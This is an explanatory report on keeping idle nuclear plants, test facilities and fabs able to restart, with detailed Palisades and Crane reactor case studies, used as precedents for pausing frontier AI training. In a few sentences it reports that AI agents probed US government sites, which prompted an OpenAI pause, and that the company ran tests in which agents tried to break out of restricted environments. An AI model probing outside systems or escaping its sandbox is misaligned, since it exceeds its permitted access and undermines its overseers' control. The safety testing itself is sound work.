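# Mothballing and restarting nuclear plants, chip fabs and particle accelerators as precedents for an AI pause

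## What it means to halt a large facility and keep it able to restart

Mothballing means taking a facility out of use for a long time while preserving it for a possible return. Owners and governments have mothballed nuclear power plants, semiconductor fabs (the factories that make computer chips) and particle accelerators, or shut them down in milder ways, for anywhere from weeks to decades. These cases can inform what state the owner of a frontier AI project would keep it in after agreeing to stop training, what that would cost, and how fast training could resume.

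A frontier training programme is the work a company does to produce its next and most capable model. It needs data centres with many thousands of AI chips, which spend weeks or months on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. It also needs researchers to decide what to try next. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how inspectors could police a halt, notes that testing new ideas takes computing power and that few people can push the frontier. A company under such a halt could still serve its existing models to customers, so its data centres would not have to shut down.

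Several groups want a halt, or at least the means to impose one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a deal under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training while people kept the use of current AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible,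 then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

A few short halts to AI training have already happened. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks from late July 2026 after a security incident and stopped again in September after another (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It resumed on 1 October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). These halts all run to weeks, so evidence about longer ones has to come from other industries. A reactor may be a good precedent for one part of the problem, such as keeping experts on the payroll, and a poor one for another, so anyone who uses it as a precedent has to explain why the comparison holds.

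### From hot standby to decommissioning

Between normal operation and demolition, a facility can be in one of several states.

| State | Condition of the facility | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Hot (or warm) standby | Idle, with systems running and staff in place | Hours to weeks |
| Cold standby | Off, but under preservation and with part of the staff | Months to a few years, under a plan |
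| Mothballing | Out of use for a long time, under preservation | Possible, often with no date |
| Decommissioning | Closed for good, with dismantling planned or under way | None |

Cold shutdown is an operating mode of a nuclear reactor, with fuel loaded and the coolant below 93 °C at atmospheric pressure. A working reactor enters it before every refuelling, so it does not belong in the table.

A coal-fired power station is a simple example of what these states involve. It burns coal to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. While the plant runs, operators carefully control the water's chemistry to maintain a thin oxide film that protects the steel. When the plant stops, air can get in, and damp steel exposed to air begins to pit. Layup is the physical work of preserving idle equipment, and at a coal plant most of that work is preventing water and oxygen from reaching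 the metal together.

Operators can keep a power plant in hot standby for a night or a weekend. They leave the boiler full, hot and under pressure so that steam keeps the air out, and they keep the vacuum pumps running on the condenser, where used steam turns back into water. Power Magazine's *Layup Practices for Fossil Plants*, by a chemist at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a return to service of 12 to 24 hours in the quickest cases and up to 72 hours in others. A plant's design also limits how fast it can start. The US Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020), based on the agency's survey of generators, reports that some coal and nuclear plants need more than half a day to go from off to full output. OpenAI's September halt looks like hot standby. During the halt, the company had teams of AI agents try to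 break out of their restricted environments, so staff and at least some of the machines were working, and training restarted within two weeks of the incident.

The plant cools over several weeks, and the operators have to choose how to preserve it. In wet layup, they leave the water in place, chemically treated and stripped of oxygen, and add nitrogen as the boiler cools to keep air out. The unit can then restart quickly, but people have to keep checking the gas and the water chemistry. In dry layup, they drain the equipment while it is still hot, let the leftover heat help dry it, and then circulate dehumidified air. This protects the equipment better over a long stop and costs less to maintain, but the restart is slower because a crew must reconnect pipes, realign valves and refill the system with treated water. *Wilson Station* (2013), a layup plan for a Kentucky coal plant, relies on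 the principle that steel does not rust where relative humidity stays below 35%, and provides one air circuit for the boiler and turbine and another for the generator. A plant in this condition, with some of its crew and a plan to return, is in cold standby.

The clearest definitions of longer shutdowns are in the rules of NASA, the American space agency, which owns wind tunnels and other test facilities that go unused for years. *Guidance on the Stand Down, Mothball, and Reactivation of Ground Test Facilities*, by Volkman and Dunn, gives these definitions. A facility is on standby if deactivation, idleness and reactivation should together take 36 months or less, and mothballed if they generally take longer. In a mothballed building, workers have removed hazardous materials and prepared the utilities for a long idle period, but fire detection and some corrosion protection stay on. A facility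 with no reactivation plan counts as abandoned. NASA's rules assume that nobody occupies any inactive facility, but a nuclear site could not be left unoccupied because spent fuel needs operators and guards even when the reactor is off.

Operators often don't know how long a halt will last, though all of this depends on it. Power Magazine describes short outages that turn into long ones and then need equipment, such as nitrogen supplies or dehumidifiers, that takes time to buy and assemble. A turbine's own warmth keeps it dry for the first few days, but moisture starts to collect as the metal cools, and a crew without a plan has to guess when to step in. Many utilities don't use even the known methods. In an EPRI survey, only 37% routinely put nitrogen in the boiler, and only 6% protected the turbine. A pause in AI training that was planned to last weeks but kept being extended would raise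 the same difficulty, since its managers would have prepared for a short halt.

### The four costs of a halt

Halting a large facility has four costs. The stopping cost covers draining and sealing the equipment, correcting the drawings to match the plant as it stands, and writing down what the operators know. The holding cost is the yearly expense of keeping the idle facility able to restart. The restart cost is the one-off bill for repair, staffing, licensing and requalification (tests to show that equipment, processes or staff again meet the standard required for operation). The fourth cost is decay. It requires no payment during the halt, but it raises the restart cost with every idle year.

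An owner can trade spending on deactivation and upkeep against the time and cost of bringing the facility back, and Volkman and Dunn recommend studying this tradeoff system by system. Cutting the early spending defers the work and usually adds to it. They put the ordinary upkeep of a high-value test facility at 2–4% of its replacement value each year, excluding upgrades, or $1 million to $2 million for a $50 million facility. Mothballing lowers the yearly figure, though NASA expects the first year to cost more because it includes the preparation. Volkman and Dunn judge that the whole process probably costs at most a tenth as much as building a new facility later. This is a rule of thumb from two wind-tunnel engineers, and it may not hold for a reactor or a fab.

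The effects of skipping preservation are better established, because owners of test facilities have repeatedly abandoned a facility and later paid much more to reactivate it than preservation would have cost. The equipment had deteriorated, the documents were in disorder, and parts removed for use at other sites had to be replaced. Even with good preservation, the cost of restarting grows as the halt continues, though more slowly. Eventually restarting no longer makes economic sense, and the four costs together determine how long a halt can last before that happens.

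Owners can also spend money to shorten restart time, the time from the decision to restart to normal operation. It is short in hot standby because the owner keeps paying for heat and crews. How much a faster restart is worth depends on what the owner loses by waiting. A coal plant that misses a cold week loses a week of sales, while an AI company that waits may also lose its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Taking better care of idle machines does not reduce the loss of a lead. That loss shrinks only if competitors stop too, which is the main argument for halting by agreement.

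### What decays

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Ageing Management of Nuclear Power Plants during Delayed Construction Periods* (2021), which draws on the experience of 12 countries, distinguishes physical ageing of equipment from obsolescence. An idle plant also ages differently from a running one, because its parts sit in conditions that normal operation does not produce. According to EPRI Journal's *Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), the condition of a few large items, such as the steam generators, turbines and main transformers, often matters more than the state of the plant as a whole. Owners who neglect these items tend to find the damage late in the restart, when it is expensive to repair. The same article reports that wet layup with strict chemistry control has kept a reactor's steam supply system sound for more than a decade, so a long halt need not ruin the hardware.

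Skilled staff are harder to preserve. When a facility sits idle, its experts take other jobs and their knowledge goes with them. At reactors, training and licensing operators is often on the critical path, so a delay there delays the whole restart. EPRI Journal adds that safety culture and informal expertise are hard to rebuild once lost. Good records make up for some of this loss. They can show a component's condition and spare the owner an inspection, but only if someone has kept them in order.

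A licence to operate can also lapse or fall behind the rules. No American statute forbids restarting a permanently closed reactor, but the process becomes much more complex if dismantling has gone ahead without a restart in mind. Rules also change while a plant stands idle. When Kori 2, a reactor in South Korea, restarted after a long shutdown, it was the first to do so after fully meeting new requirements for severe accidents. NEI Magazine reported that the regulator confirmed ten safety measures and the replacement of cables, and that the length of the shutdown led to intensive inspections of safety-related pumps and valves. An owner who budgets only for restoring the plant to its old condition will therefore budget too little.

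The remaining losses occur outside the facility. Suppliers drop product lines or close, and EPRI Journal lists neglect of the supply chain among the obstacles that restart projects have met. Another generator may have taken the grid capacity that a power station once used. A fab's customers will have found other sources of chips. Newer technology can leave even a perfectly preserved facility without a purpose, a danger that Volkman and Dunn include in their list.

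### Who pays and who may order the restart

Why a facility stops largely determines who pays for the idle years and who can end them. If it stops because prices are low, the owner pays and restarts it when prices recover, subject to any licence. EPRI Journal describes nuclear plants that closed for economic reasons as potentially recoverable, since no technical fault closed them. The owner also pays for a halt for repair, which ends when the work is done and the tests succeed.

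After a safety failure, the owner usually still pays but may no longer have the power to restart. At a nuclear plant, the regulator decides. OpenAI's halts were also for safety, but no outside body could decide whether training restarted, so that decision stayed with the company that wanted to train. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company told the Associated Press it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

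Under a treaty, governments rather than the owner decide to halt a facility. The owner may not have wanted to stop, so who pays the holding cost becomes a matter for negotiation, and another country may treat a restart as a breach. The end date can also be vague, even when a government acts alone. The United States paid to keep a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, in cold standby as insurance, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Cold Standby Program at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2003) found that the department had not clearly defined when the programme would end.

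For any halted facility, we therefore need to know what it cost to stay ready to restart, and who had to be convinced of what. The first question covers all four costs and the restart time that the money bought. The answer to the second depends on the reason for the halt. An owner waiting out a slump has nobody to convince. An owner shut down for safety must persuade a regulator that the plant is fit to run again. Under a treaty, a rival has to believe that the plant will stay off. A halt is credible to the extent that other parties have good reason to believe it will last as long as promised. One test of credibility is breakout time, the time a party that abandons the halt needs to reach the result the halt was meant to prevent.

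An AI pause may become less credible the longer it lasts, unlike the shutdown of a boiler, which generally becomes harder to restart the longer it stands. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries in which computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism requires only that chips keep improving or accumulating while training is stopped.

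## Palisades: reopening a reactor that had been closed for good

The Palisades nuclear plant is on Lake Michigan in Covert Township, Michigan. Its single reactor, which produced 805 megawatts of electricity (MWe), ran from 1971 until May 2022. The owner then closed it permanently and moved it straight into decommissioning, without mothballing it or putting it into standby. No American company has ever restarted a reactor from decommissioning. Palisades has come closest. At the end of November 2026, the reactor had fuel in its core, but its operators had not yet started a nuclear reaction. It is the best American example of what a restart takes when nobody has prepared for one.

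### Closure and reversal

Entergy, the utility that owned Palisades, announced in 2016 that it would close the plant because of poor conditions in the energy market. It first planned to stop in 2018 and later moved the date to 2022. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading under way for Palisades restart, Holtec announces* (2026), the reactor stopped on 20 May 2022, and workers had removed all its fuel by 10 June. Later that month Holtec, a company that manages nuclear waste and dismantles reactors, took over the plant. Wesoff (2024) reported in *The hottest trend in nuclear power* that Holtec planned to finish decommissioning by 2041 and had no experience operating a nuclear plant.

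Holtec changed its plan within weeks. Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group that opposes the restart, dates the company's decision to restart from a Holtec document of 5 July 2022, which the group obtained through a freedom of information request. Holtec and Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, announced the restart plan on 9 September.

The short gap helped in some ways. Holtec had done only limited dismantling, and about two-thirds of the reactor's fuel, stored in a pool on the site, was still new enough to use again. But Entergy had spent years planning for a final closure, and for many months after the reversal Holtec did not give the steam generators the care needed for a return to service.

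### How a closed plant regained permission to operate

The owner of a US reactor that is closing permanently sends the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), two certifications, one that operation has permanently ended and one that the fuel has been permanently removed from the reactor vessel. Once the NRC has filed them, the owner may not run the reactor or put fuel into it. The licence survives in a reduced form, and the Palisades licence was not due to expire until March 2031. The NRC also switches to a lighter inspection programme and lets the owner cut back on security and emergency planning, since a reactor without fuel is less dangerous.

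No rule set out how to return a retired reactor to service. In 2021 the NRC had turned down a petition to write criteria for this, stating that it could consider such requests under its existing rules. So in March 2023 Holtec proposed to undo, one at a time, the legal changes that had made Palisades a decommissioning site. The NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) lists the six requests that followed.

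| Filed | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2023 | Exemption | Let Holtec withdraw the closure certifications, once |
| 6 December 2023 | Licence transfer | Move operating authority from Holtec's decommissioning company to a new one, Palisades Energy |
| 14 December 2023 | Licence amendment | Restore most of the technical limits for a working reactor |
| 9 February 2024 | Licence amendment | Restore most of the administrative controls |
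| 1 May 2024 | Licence amendment | Revise the emergency plan to cover operation |
| 24 May 2024 | Licence amendment | Revise the analysis of a break in the main steam line |

The exemption needed the most legal argument. The NRC may exempt an owner from one of its rules if the exemption is lawful, poses no undue risk to the public and is consistent with national security. The case must also involve a special circumstance, such as that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. The NRC reasoned that the certifications exist to tell the regulator and the public what the owner intends, and to set the date when lighter supervision begins. It found nothing in the rule's history to indicate that the ban on operating was meant to be irreversible.

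On 24 July 2025, almost 22 months after the first request, the NRC approved all six together. It also cancelled six exemptions that Palisades had received as a closed plant, on matters such as insurance, record keeping and emergency planning. The company withdrew its certifications on 25 August, as World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status* reported, and the plant was legally an operating reactor again. The formal declaration of permanent closure had lasted a little over three years. The word "permanent" in a legal filing is therefore weak evidence that a halt will last, at least where the body that accepted the filing can also release the owner from it.

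Opponents objected to the lack of a dedicated procedure for restarts. Blind, a former engineering director at Palisades who represented local objectors, told a panel of NRC judges that his side could not win. Nuclear News' *Will Palisades be the “comeback kid”?* (2025) reports that the objectors were faulted for citing no regulation, and that Blind replied that no regulation for a restart existed. The NRC did review the safety of each request. But Holtec sought to restore the rules that had applied to Palisades just before it closed, so the process had no natural place to ask whether the first restart of this kind should meet a higher standard, as Kori 2 in South Korea had to.

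After regaining operating status, Holtec still had to repair and test the plant, requalify the operators and load fuel under the restored limits before it could start the reactor, while an NRC panel oversaw the work. The new status also brought limits on working hours, meant to prevent fatigue, that do not apply to a closed plant. They took effect at once because the site now had both fuel and authority to operate. Because the rules assume an ordinary refuelling outage, they allow longer hours for only the first 60 days. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the company then obtained three 60-day exemptions, and in June 2026 a fourth that ran until nine days before fuel loading. The NRC's staff said that repeated exemptions were not common practice and that fatigue accumulates.

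### What happened to the steam generators

The water that cools the core of a reactor like Palisades is radioactive, so it must not reach the turbine. It flows through tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. Palisades has two steam generators, each with 8,219 tubes. The tubes are about 19 mm across, with walls just over 1 mm thick. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side of the plant and some radioactivity can get outdoors.

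Metal lattices hold the tubes in place. Deposits collect where a tube passes through a lattice, and they trap impurities that attack the tubes from outside. This causes stress corrosion cracking, in which a corrosive environment and mechanical stress together open a crack. When Holtec had the tubes inspected in 2024, about 1,163 of the 16,000 showed signs of it. This "far exceeded estimates based on previous operating history", according to an NRC summary quoted in NEI Magazine.

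Operators usually plug a cracked tube, which takes it out of service. Plugs reduce the flow through the generator, so the plant's design allows at most 15% of the tubes to be plugged. In December 2025, Paul Klein, an NRC corrosion specialist, told the regulator's outside safety advisers that inspectors had found more than 1,200 crack indications at the lattices, and that plugging every affected tube would have put one of the two generators over the limit (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2025).

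Holtec chose sleeving, in which a crew slides a short tube of more resistant alloy inside the damaged one and expands the new tube at both ends so that it holds the pressure in place of the cracked wall. Crews installed almost 3,000 sleeves. About 900 cover cracks, and the other 2,000 or so are preventive, because a sleeve low in a tube blocks later repairs higher up. Ten to twelve sleeves restrict the flow about as much as one plug. Counting both sleeves and plugs, the two generators stood at 11.1% and 6.4% against the 15% limit.

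Sleeving is an old technique. EPRI counted more than 64,000 sleeves in American plants by the end of 1996, and the vast majority worked as designed, though a few badly installed ones led to leaks. The approval in the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025) limits each sleeve to ten years of operation and requires an inspection of every sleeved tube by the end of the next refuelling outage. Holtec hopes to run the reactor until 2051, so it would need another solution long before then, perhaps the new steam generators that the opponents wanted from the start.

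Opponents and the regulator disagree about how much of the cracking happened while the plant stood idle. Gundersen (2026), a nuclear engineer and expert witness for the opponents, blames Holtec for leaving the generators without wet layup (storage in treated water) from 2022 to 2024. In a letter to the NRC's advisers, Beyond Nuclear (2025) pointed to tubes that had seemed sound but, after two years in cold water, had cracks more than 80% of the way through the wall.

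Holtec's spokesman, Patrick O'Brien, partly conceded this, telling Reuters that the results "were not entirely unpredicted" because nobody had followed the standard layup process when the plant shut down. But in the legal proceedings, Holtec (2025) argued that allegations about its care of the generators raised no material dispute over the request to use sleeves. A licensing board denied the opponents a hearing on that request in August 2025 (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 2025).

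The NRC's staff came to doubt that idleness was the main cause. Klein told the advisers that the staff had at first been unable to rule out a contribution from the shutdown, but now thought it more likely that the tubes had cracked at operating temperature. Analysts rechecked the records of earlier inspections and found faint signals at many of the same places. The pattern of the damage also pointed to heat, since about six in ten of the cracks were at the two lowest lattices on the hot side, although the thickest deposits were higher up. Klein added that the plant had been advised to do a thorough chemical cleaning around 2008 or 2009, and guessed that doing so would probably have prevented the problem. Crews did that cleaning in October 2025 and removed thousands of pounds of deposits, including 80 to 90 pounds of copper from each generator.

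The old signals are good evidence that many cracks began before the closure, but they cannot show how far those cracks grew afterwards. The 2024 inspection was the first since before the last operating cycle, so its results reflect both more than a year of operation and two years of neglect. The two effects would be easy to separate if Entergy or Holtec had inspected the tubes in the summer of 2022. The case supports a narrower conclusion than Gundersen's. Holtec went without a standard protection for two years after it had decided to restart, and nobody can now say exactly how much damage that caused.

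This uncertainty also affects forecasts for the next operating cycle. Holtec's contractor assumed that every crack had been just too small to detect at the earlier inspection and had grown only while the reactor ran. That gives an average growth rate of 9% of the wall thickness per year at full power, compared with 2.15% from industry data adjusted for the temperature at Palisades. Even at the higher rate, the contractor predicted that the tubes would meet the safety criteria for a year and a half at full power, by a small margin. If some of the growth happened during the idle years, the rate in operation must have been lower, and the same model would give a more favourable forecast. Gundersen expects the generators to fail before the next refuelling, and Beyond Nuclear argues that impurities hidden in the deposits make the industry's slow growth rates unrealistic here.

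Pressure tests on the 23 worst flaws produced no leak or burst. The NRC staff saw no tube-safety obstacle to starting up, although they were still waiting for a revised forecast. The advisers asked the staff to watch the generators very closely. Schultz, of the campaign group Michigan Safe Energy Future, told the same meeting that the NRC would never license a new plant with such narrow margins, and nobody answered the point directly. The inspection after the first cycle will test the forecast.

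### Money and staff

In September 2024, Bridge Michigan put the public subsidies for Palisades at more than $3.1 billion. That total combines three kinds of support, so it is not the price of the restart.

The largest part is a $1.52 billion loan from the Department of Energy, which Holtec has to repay. It helps finance the repairs and upgrades, according to the department's *Palisades*. Another $1.3 billion is federal grants to two rural electricity cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, which have agreed to buy all the plant's output for more than 20 years. These grants make the power cheaper for the cooperatives' members, by about a quarter in Wesoff's account, and do not pay for repairs. Hoosier's share also supports some solar power. The remaining $300 million comes from the state. The State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Support for Reopening Palisades*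 (2024) lists infrastructure upgrades, fuel purchases and workforce development among its uses.

The loan and the state money, about $1.8 billion together, are therefore the public funds that can pay for the restart itself. The actual cost could be higher, because Holtec has also invested its own money, which this total leaves out, or lower, because Holtec may not have spent the whole loan. The delay has presumably raised the cost, since a large workforce has been on the site for much longer than Holtec planned.

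Palisades had 600 employees when it closed and 220 at its lowest point. The latest published count, as of April 2025, was 560, plus hundreds of contractors. The Department of Energy expected up to 650 permanent jobs. About half of those who left had found nuclear jobs elsewhere. Nuclear News describes one chemist who moved to a plant in Arkansas in 2022 and returned in 2024 to rebuild the chemistry team. Retired reactor operators came back to train recruits, and about 200 of the workers were to be new to the industry. Senior operators need 18 months of training to qualify, so Holtec had to begin hiring long before it had permission to run the reactor.

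Keeping the 380 people who left would have cost about $45 million a year in wages, based on the staff's average salary of $117,845 while the plant was running. That is a small fraction of the loan. Entergy had no reason to pay those wages, because it did not expect the plant to reopen and would not have gained if it did. Holtec had a reason from July 2022, but at that point it had neither a loan nor a buyer for the power.

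### Eleven months past the target

Holtec aimed to have Palisades running by the end of 2025. When the federal loan closed in September 2024, Jigar Shah, who ran the Department of Energy's loan office, told reporters the job would take "a couple of years", which has turned out to be closer than Holtec's target. In April 2025 the company still believed it was on schedule. Mike Mlynarek, then in charge of the site, compared the work to 18 refuelling outages in a row.

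Holtec had permission to operate the plant from August 2025, but repairs and upgrades still held up the restart. In June 2026 it still had to replace an air compressor and the rotor of a feed pump turbine, upgrade the fuel-handling system, and restore valves and the switchyard. The company told the NRC that it could not predict how long this would take, because such jobs often uncover unknown problems and each must finish before the tests that depend on it can begin. In July, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported that the last major projects were complete, though more than 5,000 smaller tasks remained.

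Crews began loading fuel at the end of August. On 21 September Holtec announced that it had stopped loading because a fuel assembly had tilted over after the handling machine released it. An assembly is a bundle of fuel rods, and the core holds 204 assemblies. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it, but the NRC also had to amend the licence to allow this one-time method, which it did on 13 October. The crew moved the assembly to the storage pool on 21 October.

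EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast* (2026) summarises an NRC report, also dated 13 October, that found a "chilled work environment" in the supply-chain and quality-assurance departments, where workers were reluctant to raise concerns. Most other staff felt able to speak up, and the inspectors found no violations or significant safety issues. The reluctance is still a concern for a restart because these departments help make sure that replacement parts and repairs meet the required standard. It also fits EPRI Journal's warning that safety culture is hard to rebuild after a long shutdown, although one report cannot show whether the closure, the schedule or the management was to blame.

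At the end of October, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited the plant and predicted that it would restart before the end of the year (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*). Michigan Public, a local broadcaster, reported that he called late November possible. Holtec gave no date. On 30 November, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that all 204 fuel assemblies were in place, the lid was back on the reactor vessel and the plant was in cold shutdown. By then, more than four years had passed since Holtec announced the restart. The company still had to finish testing the control and safety systems, bring the coolant up to normal temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages.

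## Three Mile Island Unit 1: a reactor closed in 2019 and due back in 2027

Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River about 10 miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again. The accident did not damage Unit 1, but its owner at the time, Exelon, closed it on 20 September 2019 because it was losing money. On 20 September 2024 its current owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor, which it has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center.

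Like Palisades, Crane went into decommissioning with no plan to restart. Holtec changed its plans for Palisades only weeks after the plant closed, whereas Crane had been idle for five years. Constellation describes the Crane project as ahead of schedule, although the longer idle period should have made the restart harder.

### Why it closed and what brought it back

Crane could not compete with cheap natural gas, and the state offered no payment for carbon-free power, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). The plant was running well, though. In its last year it produced over 99% of the electricity it could have made at constant full power, according to *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* by Moore, who leads Constellation's licensing work for the restart.

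In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the plant for 20 years to supply its data centres (Acharya 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). This changed the plant's economics, because Exelon had no such buyer when it closed the reactor in 2019.

The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) puts the cost of the restart at $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt for the 835-megawatt plant. A $1 billion federal loan that closed in November 2025 will cover part of it. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* lists powering data centres and helping "to win the AI race" among the benefits. Constellation does not appear to have published its spending so far, so the $1.6 billion is still an estimate and could be too low.

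Before the closure, the plant employed more than 600 full-time workers on an annual payroll of about $60 million. Exelon, like Entergy at Palisades, had no reason to keep paying them after the reactor closed. Keeping all of them from 2019 to 2024 would have cost roughly $300 million, less than a fifth of the restart estimate, though some repairs would still have been needed.

### What five idle years did to the equipment

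Constellation had the steam generators inspected in spring 2024, several months before it announced the restart. Exelon had replaced them in 2009, so they had been in service for only ten years. Moore reports no abnormal conditions, while the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* reports some degradation, but not enough to have threatened the tubes' strength or leak-tightness during the last operating cycle.

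After inspecting the main transformers, which raise the voltage of the plant's output for the grid, however, Constellation concluded that it had to buy new ones. It also inspected the main generator and put it into long-term layup. Moore gives no result for the turbine.

Decommissioning had not gone far. Workers had moved all the used fuel into dry casks, drained the fuel pool, and drained and switched off most major systems, but they had removed no major components. In autumn 2025 crews reversed some of the decommissioning work by removing concrete from the fuel transfer tube, the passage for moving fuel in and out of the reactor building. They also rebuilt the main brake and replaced the wheel bearings on the building's heavy crane. According to the NRC's *Decommissioning Inspection Report 05000289/2025001 and Restart Inspection Report 05000289/2025002* (2026), inspectors watched the crane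 lift its full rated load and found no violations of more than minor significance in 2025.

The plant's good condition at closure probably explains part of the contrast with Palisades, where inspectors found cracks in more than a thousand steam generator tubes. Constellation also took the safer course of checking its steam generators before publicly committing to a restart, while Holtec announced its restart about two years before the inspection that found the cracks. Constellation runs a fleet of reactors, whereas Holtec had never run one. Crane also benefits from coming second, since the NRC is applying its experience with Palisades to later restarts. With only two plants to compare, nobody can say how much each difference matters.

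Crane also looks better in this comparison than it should, because it has not yet reached the stages at which Palisades fell behind. Holtec too believed it was on schedule eight months before its target date. Repairs, testing and fuel loading later delayed Palisades, and Constellation still has much of that work ahead.

### Rebuilding the operator workforce

After a permanent closure, a reactor's owner no longer needs people licensed to run it, and Exelon cut training at Crane back to what decommissioning required. When NRC inspectors examined the training facilities in the second half of 2025, Crane had no licensed operators, and none of its operating procedures were approved for use.

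Constellation (2025) announced that by November 2025 the plant had more than 500 employees, over 80% of the staff it needed. That total combines engineers, mechanics and technicians with trainee operators, so it does not show how many people were training to run the reactor. It also does not show how many employees had worked there before.

Trainees practise on a simulator, a full copy of the control room connected to a computer model of the plant. Exelon was not required to keep one after the closure. Staff stopped maintaining it and took parts for other uses (NRC, *Plant Reference Simulator Inspection Report 05000289/2025010*, 2026). Constellation then had to rebuild it to match the control room as it stood in January 2018, using photographs the simulator's coordinator had taken at that time. The repair list included a missing module from the simulated system that shuts the reactor down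 automatically.

Constellation then had to requalify the rebuilt simulator. It compared the simulator's behaviour with records from the real plant at three steady power levels, and ran 11 tests of sudden disturbances, such as the loss of all the water feeding the steam generators. It also replayed three past events, including one in which a control rod dropped into the core. The inspectors found no discrepancies in these results. But they could not finish comparing the simulator with the real control room, because work on the simulator was much further along than work on the control room. Constellation had to write a new procedure to keep the two matched until the plant restarts.

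The first class of operators reached its licensing exam in August 2026, almost two years after Constellation announced the restart, even though the company already runs other reactors and trains operators for them. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Approval* (2026) set aside two weeks for the written and practical tests. A second exam is due in April 2027. If Exelon had kept even a small licensed crew and a working simulator, Constellation could have started with them. An inspection of the hardware would not have revealed that they were gone.

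### The lost right to feed the grid

The plant had also lost its right to supply the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, gives generators capacity interconnection rights. These let a plant feed a set number of megawatts into the grid at a particular point and sell PJM a commitment to be available when needed. PJM (2025) explained in a filing about its general rules that the rights last for one year after a plant closes, so Crane's would have run out in September 2020, four years before anyone announced a restart.

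Constellation had to apply again to connect the reactor to the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, agreed to an early connection, which let the company move its target from 2028 to 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*). But the reactor could have been ready years before the grid could carry its full output. That depended on other projects, including hundreds of miles of new high-voltage lines as far away as West Virginia, with completion dates as late as December 2030 (RTO Insider, *Constellation Asks FERC PJM Tariff Waivers for Crane*).

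Constellation found a way to avoid part of the wait by using another of its power stations. Eddystone, near Philadelphia, has two 380 MW gas and oil units. Constellation had planned to retire them in May 2025, but emergency orders from the Department of Energy kept them running. In its *Crane Waiver Request* (2026), Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power network, to let it move the units' rights to Crane. It argued that Eddystone could obey the emergency orders without those rights, by selling electricity when it ran but no longer selling a commitment to be available.

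PJM's independent market monitor objected that the request failed FERC's tests for a waiver, Utility Dive reported. One of those tests is that a waiver must not harm third parties. FERC approved the request on 1 June 2026. It reasoned that the transfer would harm nobody and could "potentially" allow Crane to operate fully before the end of 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

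This only partly solved the problem. The 760 MW of transferred rights cover about 91% of the plant's output, and FERC did not promise that the network could carry all of that from the first day. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) noted that Constellation's executives had said they could restart in 2027 even if FERC refused, though perhaps without delivering full power. The company was also lucky to own a nearby plant that was due to retire, since an owner with a single site would have had nothing to transfer. An AI company that gave up its power supply during a long pause could face the same problem, even if all its chips still worked.

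### The regulator's reviews and the restart date

Constellation is seeking one exemption and three licence amendments to restore its authority to operate, following the route that Palisades opened. It requested the exemption in November 2024, and the NRC was still considering the request 22 months later, about as long as the whole Palisades review took. Licensing at Crane has not been clearly faster, though Constellation did not file its last amendment request until October 2025.

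The NRC did settle some smaller matters in 2026. It amended the licence to let the plant receive new fuel, since the old wording covered only used fuel (NRC's *Amendment to Renewed Facility License*). In September it completed its environmental review and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation told World Nuclear News that the restart was still ahead of schedule.

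Many inspections remain. The NRC's *Updated Restart Inspection Activity Plan for Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026) includes these steps, whose dates may move if repairs run late:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | First operator licensing exam |
| 30 November to 18 December 2026 | Fire protection inspections |
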